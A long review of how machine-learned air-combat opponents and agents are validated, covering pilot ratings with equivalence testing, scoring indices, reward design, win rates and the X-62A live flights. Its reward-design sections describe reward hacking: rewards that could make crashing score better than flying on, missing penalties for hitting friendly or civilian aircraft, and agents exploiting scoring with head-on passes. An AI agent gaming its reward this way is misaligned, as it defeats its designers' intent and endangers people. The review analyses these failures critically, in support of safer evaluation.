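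An earlier attempt had produced scripts of if-then rules instead of finite-state machines. An aircraft that was attacking one enemy while another attacked it could switch back and forth between attack and defence, because small movements by the two enemies triggered different rules. Toubman concedes that this might have worked well in automated fights, but he considered it too unlike a human pilot's behaviour to use in training. Toubman and colleagues had argued that leaving the expert-written pieces unaltered helps to keep behaviour in line with doctrine, but the switching shows that sensible rules can still combine into unwanted behaviour.

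The change to finite-state machines also made the machine models more like the professional ones. Each machine model had a professional counterpart with the same starting formation, the same structure and mostly the same states, so some similarity in the ratings was likely from the start. A third set of models, with the variants picked at random, would have shown whether the 80 fights made any difference that a pilot could notice.

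### Putting both kinds of model in front of pilots

Toubman's validation procedure has five steps:

1. Select models written by professionals as a baseline.
2. Generate models by machine learning.
3. Run both in simulations with human pilots.
4. Have experts rate the recorded behaviour on a questionnaire.
5. Test whether the two sets of ratings are equivalent.

The comparison used four machine-generated models and four written by professionals. The pilots flew in the Fighter 4-Ship, a set of four networked cockpit mock-ups at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Sixteen were serving F-16 pilots from Volkel Airbase, ranging from wingmen to weapons instructors, and a former F-16 pilot stepped in when one of them had to leave. They fought the eight models in random order without knowing which were machine-generated. A fight ended when one side had lost all four aircraft.

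Human opponents matter because a simulated fighter's behaviour depends on what it reacts to. In training, the program had fought only scripts in two formations, and the pilots could do things that those scripts never did. The pilots' own flying also varied, so if a team flew badly against a machine model and well against its professionally written counterpart, a rater might attribute the difference to the models.

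The sessions produced 33 recordings, which included the pilots' radio traffic and cockpit displays. Toubman had hoped every rater could assess all 33 in three hours, but a trial with two weapons instructors showed that this was too many. He reduced the pool to 16 recordings from two teams that had each faced all eight models, and gave each rater ten of them.

The five raters were serving F-16 pilots from another base, Leeuwarden, and all were qualified weapons instructors. The trial had also shown that instructors could not judge how intelligent the opponents were, or how well they tested the pilots, without knowing the pilots' experience, so Toubman gave the raters this information. A tactic that troubles a new wingman may not challenge an instructor, so the ratings reflect the pilot's experience as well as the opponent's behaviour.

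### The questionnaire

Toubman developed the questionnaire, the Assessment Tool for Air Combat CGFs (ATACC), with four former instructor pilots. CGFs are computer-generated forces, here the simulated opponents. The group wanted to measure how challenging, aware of the situation and realistic the opponents were.

Toubman's group first tried to attach each level of the scale to a concrete event, so that a rater would only have to recognise it. The group could not find events that an observer could identify objectively and that also indicated how well the opponents had performed over the whole fight. The JSAF team faced the same difficulty when it turned "air superiority" into propositions. Toubman's group therefore left the judgement to the rater, who marks how often a behaviour occurred, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". For a ninth item, the rater marks agreement with a general statement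 about whether the opponents tested the pilots' skills, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

Some raters were uncomfortable relying on gut feeling, because their training had taught them to work with measurable quantities. They also accepted that nobody would need their insight if numbers could fully describe the behaviour. But a program could answer parts of the questionnaire. One item asks how often the opponents came within "factor range", the distance at which pilots have to account for an opponent in their tactics. Once an instructor has set that distance for the scenario, a program can calculate the answer from the aircraft positions, and the raters can concentrate on items such as intelligence.

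### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary statistical test measures the evidence against the assumption that two groups have the same average. When ratings are few or inconsistent, the test will usually not detect a difference, even if there is one. Researchers who collect too little data could therefore conclude, without good evidence, that machine-generated opponents match those written by professionals.

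In equivalence testing, the analyst must show that two groups are similar, rather than that they differ. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that no study can show that a difference is exactly zero. The analyst instead sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and tests whether the true difference lies within it. Toubman used the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). The machine and professional models count as equivalent only if one test shows that the machine models do not score lower by more than the margin and the other shows that they do not score higher by more than the margin.

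Eurachem's *TOST leaflet* describes how to get the same answer from a confidence interval. With the usual 5% error rate, the two groups are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

In an invented study, models written by professionals average 3.4 on an item and machine-generated models average 3.2. Before collecting any ratings, the instructors decided that a difference of half a point would not matter. The table shows how the result depends on the number of ratings when the averages stay the same.

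| Ratings of each kind of model | Difference | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test, margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.2 | −0.71 to 0.31 | No difference found | Not shown |
| 80 | −0.2 | −0.45 to 0.05 | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 500 | −0.2 | −0.30 to −0.10 | Different | Equivalent |

With 20 ratings, neither test is conclusive, because the true difference could be zero or more than half a point. With 500, both results are correct even though they seem to contradict each other, because the machine models do score lower, but by an amount the instructors had said was too small to matter.

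If the instructors had allowed a margin of a full point, 20 ratings would have been enough to declare equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that analysts are normally expected to choose the margin before seeing any data, and that this can be difficult.

### The ratings

The table gives the average ratings, the margin for each item and Toubman's result. "Red" means the simulated opponents and "blue" means the human pilots. Toubman reversed the scores for the fourth item, so a higher number there means red interfered more with blue's shots.

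| Item | Professional models | Machine models | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red forced blue to change its tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.80 | Equivalent |
| Red forced blue to change its rules for taking shots | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.94 | Equivalent |
| Red was within factor range | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | Different |
| Blue could fire without threat from red (reversed) | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | Undecided |
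| Red acted on blue's geometry | 3.29 | 3.42 | 0.59 | Equivalent |
| Red acted on the zone where blue's missiles are effective | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.73 | Different |
| Red flew with kinematic realism | 3.82 | 3.70 | 0.70 | Equivalent |
| Red's behaviour was intelligent | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | Equivalent |
| Red tested blue's tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | 0.60 | Equivalent |

Six of the nine items were found equivalent. Toubman ran an ordinary test on the other three, which found a difference in two and was inconclusive for one. He concludes that the machine models are valid for training "to a moderate extent", and declines to express the result as a percentage because it would be meaningless. The thesis's final chapter calls validation a challenge that remains "somewhat open".

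He also sees the two differences as a good sign because he takes the higher ratings as evidence that the machine models were more challenging. This is plausible for factor range, which the questionnaire counts under challenge, but the item about blue's missile zone belongs to situational awareness. The machine models averaged slightly lower on the only item directly about whether the opponents tested the pilots, even though they came closer more often.

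The item on realistic flight is the weakest of the six equivalent ones. Several raters called it unclear or said they had no way to judge it, and it received only 42 ratings, while most items received 52.

### A margin calculated from the ratings

Toubman had no regulator to prescribe a margin and no earlier study to take one from. He used a formula by Tom Juzek, who had run a large number of simulated tests to find a coefficient that gives TOST suitable error rates. Juzek and Kizach (2019), in *How to Set Delta in the Two-One-Sided T-tests Procedure (TOST)*, present a method of this kind, with simulations based on data from linguistics and other sciences. Toubman's published margins match

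margin = 4.58 × s / √n

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, and n is the average number of ratings per group, 26 for most items.

A fixed formula prevents a researcher from picking whichever margin gives the desired answer. However, neither s nor n measures how large a difference would matter to a trainee. If Toubman had collected seven ratings per group with the same spread, the margin for factor range would have grown from 1.0 to 1.9 points, nearly half the length of the scale.

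The formula also makes the equivalence test behave much like the ordinary test it was supposed to replace. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is about s × √(2/n), so the margin is always about 4.58 / √2 = 3.24 standard errors. The 90% confidence interval extends about 1.68 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, so it fits inside the margin whenever that difference is below 3.24 − 1.68 = 1.56 standard errors. In the ordinary test, a difference is significant above about 2.01 standard errors. An item therefore passes as equivalent when its difference is well short of significance in the ordinary test. The one undecided item, with a difference of 1.81 standard errors, fell between the two thresholds.

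Toubman's confidence intervals show how many of the nine items would have counted as equivalent under other margins. With a margin of half a point on every item, only three would pass: geometry, realistic flight and intelligence. The item on testing blue's skills would miss by 0.002. With a margin of a full point, eight would pass and only factor range would fail. Because the same ratings can give three, six or eight equivalent items depending on the margin, the study needs a reason for its choice that a pilot would recognise. The instructors who helped write the questionnaire could have supplied one by saying in advance how much less often an opponent could threaten the pilots before they would stop using it.

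### How far the raters agreed

The JSAF study had only one commander, so it could not measure agreement between experts. Toubman had five raters and could calculate an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters rank items in the same way and near 0 when their ratings have little in common. He reports a value of 0.651 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 0.770), which he describes as moderate agreement.

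The figure of 0.651 matches the reliability of the average of all five raters, because it equals 1 − 1/2.86, where 2.86 is the published test statistic. For a single rater, the same statistic gives a reliability of (2.86 − 1) / (2.86 + 4), or about 0.27. An air force that asked one weapons instructor to approve a new opponent would therefore get a much less reliable judgement than 0.651 suggests.

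The agreement about the opponents may be lower still. The published degrees of freedom imply 64 rated items, but there were only 16 recordings, so the calculation must have counted each combination of recording and question as a separate item. Raters who all think that red rarely changes blue's shooting rules and usually flies realistically would then raise the agreement figure, even if they disagreed about which recordings showed the better opponents. Calculating agreement separately for each question would remove this effect.

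Disagreement over a confusing question also makes it easier for the machine models to pass the equivalence tests, because it increases the spread of the ratings, which widens the margin.

The tests also treat the ratings as independent, although they came from five people watching recordings of eight models. More raters would give a better estimate for these eight models, but Toubman would need more models to learn whether the next machine-generated model will be as good. He lists the small number of raters as a limitation, along with the questionnaire, which he had tested only informally.

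### What the professional models can and cannot establish

Using professional models as the benchmark makes sense only if they are good enough. Gerretsen, Toubman and Dominicus (2018), in *More than the sum of its parts*, state this as an assumption of their validation. Toubman adds that professional models have already gone through some validation during their development. The instructors' ratings offer only modest support, since on average the instructors saw intelligent behaviour from the professional models slightly less often than "sometimes". A machine model that matches this score is as good as what the air force has, which may justify using it for variety, but it isn't necessarily good.

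The professional models are also scripts, not recordings of pilots. A close match would show that the machine models resemble other software. The air force would still have to find out whether either kind of model resembles a real adversary.

Gerretsen and colleagues say they want behaviour "at least as good" as the hand-written kind, but a model can also fail TOST by scoring too high. This makes equivalence an awkward requirement for software that might improve on its benchmark. Testing for "at least as good" requires only the half of TOST that tests for lower scores. With Toubman's own margins, the machine models would pass that half on all nine items, because they scored higher on the three items where they failed the full test.

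This works only if a higher score is better, which is not always true in training. An opponent that is always within factor range might overwhelm a beginner, and an instructor may want one that makes a specific mistake for the trainee to exploit. In an earlier study, fighter pilots rated learned opponents on six qualities such as aggression and predictability. Toubman criticises that study for not specifying which scores would be desirable. His benchmark avoids that question by using the score of the professionally written behaviour as the target.

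The procedure also included no opponents that the raters should have failed. If a deliberately poor model had received similar ratings, the equivalence on six items would reflect the questionnaire's inability to distinguish good behaviour from bad more than the quality of the machine-generated behaviour. Toubman could have used two or three recordings of the existing early scripts that switched between attack and defence, which would have served the same purpose as the planted failures in the JSAF missions.

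One rater remarked that some manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. He did not know that machine models had generated them. Toubman agrees that this creativity reduced the realism and suggests filtering such manoeuvres out. That is reasonable for training against a known adversary, since pilots should practise against what they are likely to meet. In an assessment for combat, however, filtering could remove a good tactic because nobody had seen it before. Rerunning the mission many times, as with the two routes home, could show whether the manoeuvre reduces losses, which is a better reason to accept or reject it than whether it is familiar.

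Familiar behaviour has some value in combat too, because other pilots in the formation must be able to anticipate what an aircraft will do. None of the nine items covers this from a teammate's perspective. They also don't cover whether the aircraft identified its targets, stayed out of prohibited airspace or avoided hitting its own side. An opponent that sacrifices all four of its aircraft to put pressure on the trainees could receive high ratings for challenge, but the same behaviour would be a disaster in a real force. Ratings for training therefore cannot be reused as evidence for combat.

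Even for training, the ratings are a substitute for what the air force wants to know, which is whether pilots learn more. Toubman considered measuring how much pilots improved after practising against each kind of model, but dropped the idea because choosing a task, a performance measure and a training schedule each raised new problems. He recommends research on training value as a next step. The experiment would be expensive, but it could show that pilots learn a great deal from an opponent with unimpressive ratings.

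### Pilots and newer learned agents

Newer agents have far more freedom to develop their own tactics than agents that learn by dynamic scripting. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) describe a system that lets people in a simulator cockpit fly with or against such agents. They expect the agents to produce new manoeuvres that are valuable for training, whereas Toubman wanted to filter some of them out. They plan to collect feedback from real pilots but report no ratings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

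Their agents learn in a purpose-built environment and then move to VR-Forces, a military simulation that does not support the training. In the survey *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, Strand, Gorton and Bråthen (2025) identify such transfers as a major difficulty, because the two simulations may differ in flight dynamics and in the information they give the agent. Toubman largely avoided this problem by training his models in the software that also ran the opponents in the pilots' simulator. When the simulations differ, pilots should rate the agent in the one trainees will use, since good ratings in the training environment may not carry over.

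Air traffic control offers a different kind of benchmark. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) concerns tests of AI agents under a regulated assessment framework, and cites the UK Civil Aviation Authority's training objectives for new controllers. Such objectives describe what a qualified person must be able to do, so an assessor can apply them even to software that behaves nothing like earlier software. Similarly, Toubman suggests basing items in the ATACC on the competencies that F-16 pilots need for their missions. The list would need additions for software, which can make mistakes that a list for trained pilots doesn't need to mention. Toubman's first scripts, for example, alternated between attacking and defending every time an enemy moved slightly.

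## Learned air-combat agents scored by indices, rewards and win rates

Toubman's five instructors rated ten recordings each, but a learning agent may need millions of simulated steps before it flies well, too many for any panel of pilots to watch. Its developers therefore rely on numbers that the simulator calculates, such as an index used to grade an engagement, a reward used to steer the learning, or the percentage of fights the agent wins. Pilots may help to design these numbers.

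### An index for defensive patrols

An early index comes from ASA, the Brazilian simulation environment. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, wanted to advise pilots on whether to engage a particular enemy. Their setting was defensive counter-air (DCA), in which fighters patrol around a fixed point and keep enemy aircraft away from it. They graded each engagement with the DCA index:

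index = 0.2 × M + 0.4 × C + 0.4 × E

M is the share of its missiles that the aircraft still has. C measures how close the aircraft is to its patrol point, and E measures how far the enemies are from that point, averaged over all of them. Both follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For an aircraft d kilometres from the point,

C = 1 / (1 + e^(2.3 × (d − 10)))

An aircraft scores 0.99 at 8 km and 0.01 at 12 km. The curve is reversed for enemies, which contribute 0.01 at 8 km and 0.99 at 12 km.

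Subject-matter experts set the weights. The index rewards saving missiles because they are expensive and the pilot may need them later. It also rewards staying near the patrol point because the point is easier to defend from there.

To collect engagements, Dantas and colleagues simulated fights between two pairs of fighters, with four medium-range missiles per aircraft. Both pairs had the same patrol point, so they always met. The aircraft were scripted rather than learning agents, and had four tactics: patrol, engage, withdraw, and turn hard away from an incoming missile.

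The team varied starting positions, altitudes, willingness to take risks, firing rules and whether a radar warning receiver was present. It chose the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into intervals and draws from every interval, so a limited number of runs covers the whole range. The 3,729 runs, each simulating 12 minutes, took about ten days and produced 10,316 engagements.

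The team then trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the average index of an engagement from 17 facts known at its start, such as the distance between the aircraft and the range of their missiles. The model explained about 80% of the variation in the index. Its typical error was 0.054, compared with about 0.12 for always guessing the mean, so it was clearly useful within these simulations.

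Its accuracy may be lower on new fights. Each run supplied nearly three engagements on average, and the paper does not describe keeping engagements from the same run together when dividing the data for testing. Also, one of the 17 inputs is an estimate of the enemy's firing rules, which a real pilot would have to guess.

### The same score for different conduct

Here are two invented engagements in the same two-against-two setting.

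| Term | Weight | Engagement A | Engagement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles left | 0.2 | 4 of 4, so M = 1 | 0 of 4, so M = 0 |
| Own distance from the patrol point | 0.4 | 6 km, so C = 1.00 | 6 km, so C = 1.00 |
| Enemy distances from the patrol point | 0.4 | 5 km and 14 km, so E = 0.50 | 14 km and 14 km, so E = 1.00 |
| Index | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In engagement A, the aircraft never fires and one enemy gets within 5 km of the point. In engagement B, it uses every missile and keeps both enemies out. A commander who wanted the point defended would prefer B, but the weights make saving four missiles worth exactly as much as stopping one of two enemies.

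The index also has no term for what the missiles hit or for the loss of a friendly aircraft. In engagement B, the score would be 0.80 at the same distances whether the missiles brought down two enemy fighters, an airliner or nothing. The average that the model predicts covers the time from when an aircraft engages until it first withdraws or turns hard away from a missile, so it leaves out the moments just after the turn, when the missile may hit.

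Middling scores are even harder to interpret. Because the two distance curves mirror each other, C and E add up to 1 when the aircraft and its enemies are equally far from the point. The index then depends only on the missiles left and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With the same number of missiles left, a fight directly over the point and a stand-off 30 km away would get the same score. The mean score in the simulations was 0.53, within this range.

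Dantas and colleagues call the index a probability of success, but a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of such missions succeed. Nobody compared the index with a separate record of whether the point had been held. *PoKER* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate an air-to-air missile's probability of kill. This is a narrower measure, but an analyst can check such an estimate by counting hits.

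### Training a team for cannon fights

In reinforcement learning, a score shapes behaviour as well as grading it, because the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over the whole run.

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mixed teams of simulated F-16s and A-4s, an older and slower attack aircraft. The aircraft fought at close range with cannon only. Three low-level policies controlled the flying, and a "commander" policy chose which one each aircraft used for the next few moments.

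| Policy | What earns reward | What costs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Up to 0.05 per step for a good position behind the enemy | 0.1 per shot; 5 for crashing, leaving the map or being shot down |
| Attack | 1 to 10 for a kill, with more for attacking from behind; up to 0.05 per step for approaching well | The same |
| Defend | Increasing the distance from the enemy | The same |
| Commander | 1 to 5 for a kill, with more for attacking from behind | 5 for crashing, leaving the map or being shot down |

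The low-level policies learned in one-against-one fights of increasing difficulty. Their opponents first flew to random points, then chased the agent, then used the agent's own policy, and finally used a mixture of earlier policies. The commander then learned in three-against-three fights.

In 1,000 simulated fights for each team size, the best agents won 90% of the fights with three aircraft a side, 87% with five and 83% with ten. They lost 7%, 9% and 11%, and the rest were draws. Agents trained to fly and fight with a single policy won none. Although the best agents had trained only in teams of three, their win rate was only seven percentage points lower in teams of ten.

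The win rates depend partly on the opponents, which had the same three kinds of low-level policy but no commander. They chose among these policies at random, with a 70% chance of attack. The win rates therefore show that the learned commander chose better than chance, but not how it would do against another commander that had learned to coordinate its team.

Selmonaj and colleagues also let test fights last ten times as long as training fights, because larger battles otherwise mostly ended in draws. A strike force with a time-on-target window could not wait that long for its escorts to finish fighting.

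A team won by destroying every opponent, so a team of ten could lose nine aircraft and still win. The published results do not include losses. The 25% loss limit used in the 18-aircraft strike would allow a team of ten to lose only two.

### Missiles and mixed aircraft in BVR Sim

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source environment for training agents to fight with radar and long-range missiles. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. Software for each type of aircraft turns these choices into control movements.

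The reward is a weighted sum with terms for geometry, altitude, speed, survival, missile launches, hits, evading missiles and winning. A developer can switch off any term by setting its weight to zero. The environment can report each term separately, which makes it easier to see why a policy scores well.

The main win-rate test used one aircraft against one rule-based opponent, with 960 fights per condition. The policy in the table had trained only on the F-16.

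| Aircraft the policy flew | Win rate with that aircraft's own control settings | Win rate with F-16 control settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The same tactical policy won four in five fights with one aircraft and about one in five with another. With the wrong control settings, it never won in the F-22. The win rate therefore depends on the combination of policy, aircraft, control software and opponent, so approval of one combination does not extend to the same policy in another aircraft.

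Training on all five types raised the average win rate from 47.0% to 55.3%, compared with 20.0% for a scripted pilot. For two-against-two fights, Sun and Tan report only that the reward rose during training, with one run for each of two learning methods. They describe this as a check that the software works, not as evidence that the aircraft learned to coordinate.

### The distance from a large-force mission

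The ten-against-ten cannon fights involved 20 aircraft, more than the friendly force in the JSAF strike. But the fights had no strikers to protect, no assigned target, no missile sites and no agreed radio calls. All the aircraft had the same task of destroying the other side.

BVR Sim has the longer-range weapons that such a mission needs, and its simulator can run ten-against-ten engagements, but the win rates come from one-against-one fights. In the default interface, the simulator's logic chooses the target and weapon when the policy decides to fire, so the results are weak evidence of whether the policy would pick the right target. Sun and Tan list incomplete models of communications, electronic warfare, terrain and weather among the limitations.

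Research is moving towards larger teams. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reports higher win rates than existing methods for cooperative combat beyond visual range, but leaves larger numbers of aircraft and coordination between formations to future work. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that dogfighting was the most frequent learning task in earlier research, although combat beyond visual range had become the main type of air-to-air engagement.

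### Why a reward is not a standard

Developers choose rewards that help an agent learn, and these need not match what a commander would find acceptable. No commander would judge a mission by the 0.05 points an aircraft earns for sitting behind an enemy. Developers award these points because kills are rare early in training, and an agent rewarded only for kills may take a very long time to learn anything.

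The penalties can mislead in the same way if they are read as a measure of how bad each outcome is. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), destroying a friendly aircraft costs 2 points and leaving the map costs 5. The penalty for leaving the map is larger because agents do it less often and must still learn to avoid it.

An event with no term in the reward function does not change the agent's reward. The rewards of Selmonaj and colleagues contain no penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft, and no reward described in this section penalises shooting down a civilian one. These omissions are harmless as long as such events cannot happen in the simulator, but they become a problem when someone moves the agent to a simulation with civilian traffic and assumes that a high reward still means good conduct.

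An agent can also collect reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward is hackable if increasing it can reduce what the designer really wanted, and most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

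*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) uses a reward that could make crashing score better than flying on. It gives −1 for a mid-air crash, and also −1 at each step when the enemy is directly behind the agent and pointing at it. If a crash ends the fight, an agent that expects the enemy to stay behind it for ten more steps would lose about 10 points by flying on but only 1 by colliding. The paper does not report that its agents crashed to avoid the larger penalty.

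*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) blocks a similar shortcut in advance. Its agent gets the final reward only if its missile hits the opponent, and nothing if it brings the opponent down by ramming.

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest of simulated dogfights organised by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), provide a documented case of a missing reward term. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which switched between three policies. The reward for one policy included the angle to the opponent's tail, so that policy tried to get behind the opponent. The reward for the two "shooter" policies did not include that angle, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Their reward also had no penalty for flying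 too close to the opponent.

The head-on attacks suited the contest because an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, whichever way the opponent was facing. Lockheed Martin's agent came second and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The developers knew about the head-on attacks and kept them, so the attacks were not a malfunction or even clearly a hack. But two real jets flying at each other at such distances might collide, and the published scoring did not penalise that risk.

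A former pilot and Air Force officer watched a few replays of the policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied with the behaviour. Unlike the commander's verdicts on the JSAF missions, the expert's opinions were preserved only as coefficients in the reward formula, so another pilot could not tell from them which manoeuvres the expert had disliked or why.

An unusual manoeuvre may be a useful discovery rather than an exploit of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* recalls a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts thought was a mistake but that helped it win the game. Agents find both discoveries and exploits by searching for higher reward, so developers cannot use the reward to tell them apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to record measures of actual task performance separately from the reward.

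### More successful missions and more collisions

A separate measure of this kind revealed a problem in the multi-aircraft tests in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026). GURU is a system for automating engineering and operations in which fixed rules and validated models are supposed to check what learned software proposes. One of its prototypes controls teams of uncrewed aircraft in a simplified 3D simulation with limited radio range, lost messages and areas without satellite navigation.

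The friendly aircraft had to reach an objective area against an opposing team. Each simulated run, or "world", counted as a success if at least half of them reached it. During training, the opponents included scripted aircraft, pursuers that adapted to the situation, a planning program and earlier versions of the learned policy. Grosvenor and colleagues compared two stages of training in matched tests with four random seeds.

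| Measure | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds that counted as a success | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Friendly aircraft that survived | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| Worlds with a collision | 2.1% | 3.9% |

In every 1,000 worlds, the later version would succeed in 134 more than the earlier one and have a collision in 18 more. The average survival rate rose slightly, so someone who looked only at success and survival would have missed the extra collisions and approved the later version.

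The collision figures are based on few events. If each seed covered 256 worlds, as in another test in the paper, about 22 worlds had a collision before and 40 after. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The simulation also treats aircraft as points with simplified dynamics, so the 3.9% figure does not estimate how often real aircraft would collide.

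Grosvenor and colleagues do not claim that the later version is safer. They explain that the controller penalises flying too close to other aircraft. It tries out many short sequences of movements and, for each one, adds this penalty to others, such as those for being far from the goal or using too much control effort. The other penalties can outweigh the one for flying too close. The prototype's fixed rules determine which tactics are allowed and when to use a fallback, but they do not enforce separation.

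The proposed remedy is to make separation a hard constraint and have independent software check it. The checker would block any command that brought two aircraft too close, however much the command helped the mission. Because it can stop a command before the aircraft carries it out, this approach is stricter than the constraints in the driving study by Girgis and colleagues, which shaped the planner during training but still allowed some violations.

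Grosvenor and colleagues have not yet tested this remedy. The checker would need the other aircraft's current positions and their positions a few seconds ahead, in a simulation that deliberately delays and drops messages. The present controller assumes that its neighbours keep flying at constant velocity, which is unrealistic in a fight. A larger safety distance would allow for the uncertainty but would also keep more aircraft away from the objective, which might undo part of the gain in mission success. An evaluator would also want to know who collided with whom, because aircraft in a friendly formation can agree to keep their distance, while an enemy may ram them deliberately.

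### Who the opponent was

A win rate averages over the opponents in the test and can change greatly with the opponent. An early version of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent won 57 and lost 15 of 100 fights against an older version. Against a policy trained to take aggressive shots, it won 49 and lost 37.

Wins could come about in different ways, because an aircraft in the contest also lost if it went below 1,000 feet. The version of the agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the final won 191 of 300 test fights against three opponents. Eight of those wins came because the opponent flew too low. The agent may have forced the opponent down in some of these eight fights, but in others the opponent may have made a mistake that a better opponent would avoid.

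Scripted opponents are the easiest to beat this way. If a script always turns left when a missile approaches, an agent can learn to fire where a left turn is fatal. A human enemy would start turning right after losing two aircraft like this, but the script keeps turning left, so the agent's win rate measures how well it has learned that script.

Training against many opponents helps. Lockheed Martin trained its agent against 30, including earlier versions of the agent, and also had it fight itself. The company scheduled more fights against the opponents that were difficult for the agent. However, *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) notes that training against a pool of opponents may lower the win rate against one of them to raise the average.

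That matters because a real enemy can choose how to fight. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its fights against nine types of opponent and 10% against a tenth. Its average win rate is 82%, close to the result of the ten-against-ten cannon fights. An enemy that discovers the weakness will always fight like the tenth opponent, and the agent will win only 10% of the time. Against an enemy that adapts, the worst result is a better guide than the average, although the worst opponent in the test may not be the worst that exists.

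In the AlphaDogfight final, however, Heron Systems' agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the pilot lost despite changing his tactics. Agents that learn against computer opponents can therefore beat a person who adapts, at least over a few fights.

However, five simulated fights gave the pilot little time to find a weakness in the agent. The agent also had a large advantage because it had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). In a large-force mission, an enemy could hide, jam radars or send decoys, and the agent would have to assess which information was reliable before choosing an action.

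A more demanding test would stop the agent from learning and train a new opponent to defeat it or make it break a rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a similar search for dangerous situations involving a mobile robot. It warns that the testing software can also hack its reward by exploiting errors in the simulator, collecting intermediate rewards or ending the run early. An opponent that earns points for collisions might ram the agent every time. Someone would still have to watch the failures the test finds and decide which ones a good pilot could have avoided.

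## The X-62A flights: rules checked separately from winning

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent could fly head-on at its opponent without losing points for a near collision. That mattered little in simulation, but the trials were a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that put such agents in control of a real jet. ACE began in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. It started with dogfights because pilots do too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* explains that pilots must master close-range manoeuvring before they move on to escort missions or the suppression of air defences.

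Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the agents' simulated fights had no rules to stop them from exceeding the F-16's structural limits, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). The programme added such rules shortly before the live flights. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that beat a human pilot 5–0 in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its win is a poor guide to how well an agent would fight while following those rules.

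### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew different AI algorithms on it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes tests with simulated weapons against various simulated adversaries, under varying starting conditions. A safety pilot flew aboard to take over if anything went wrong. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, which Hefron said saved a year or more.

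The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) shared the aircraft that month. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. The ACE agents dogfought constructive opponents, while agents from the laboratory's own programme flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range (BVR) against a simulated adversary.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting.

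The ACE team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. It sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

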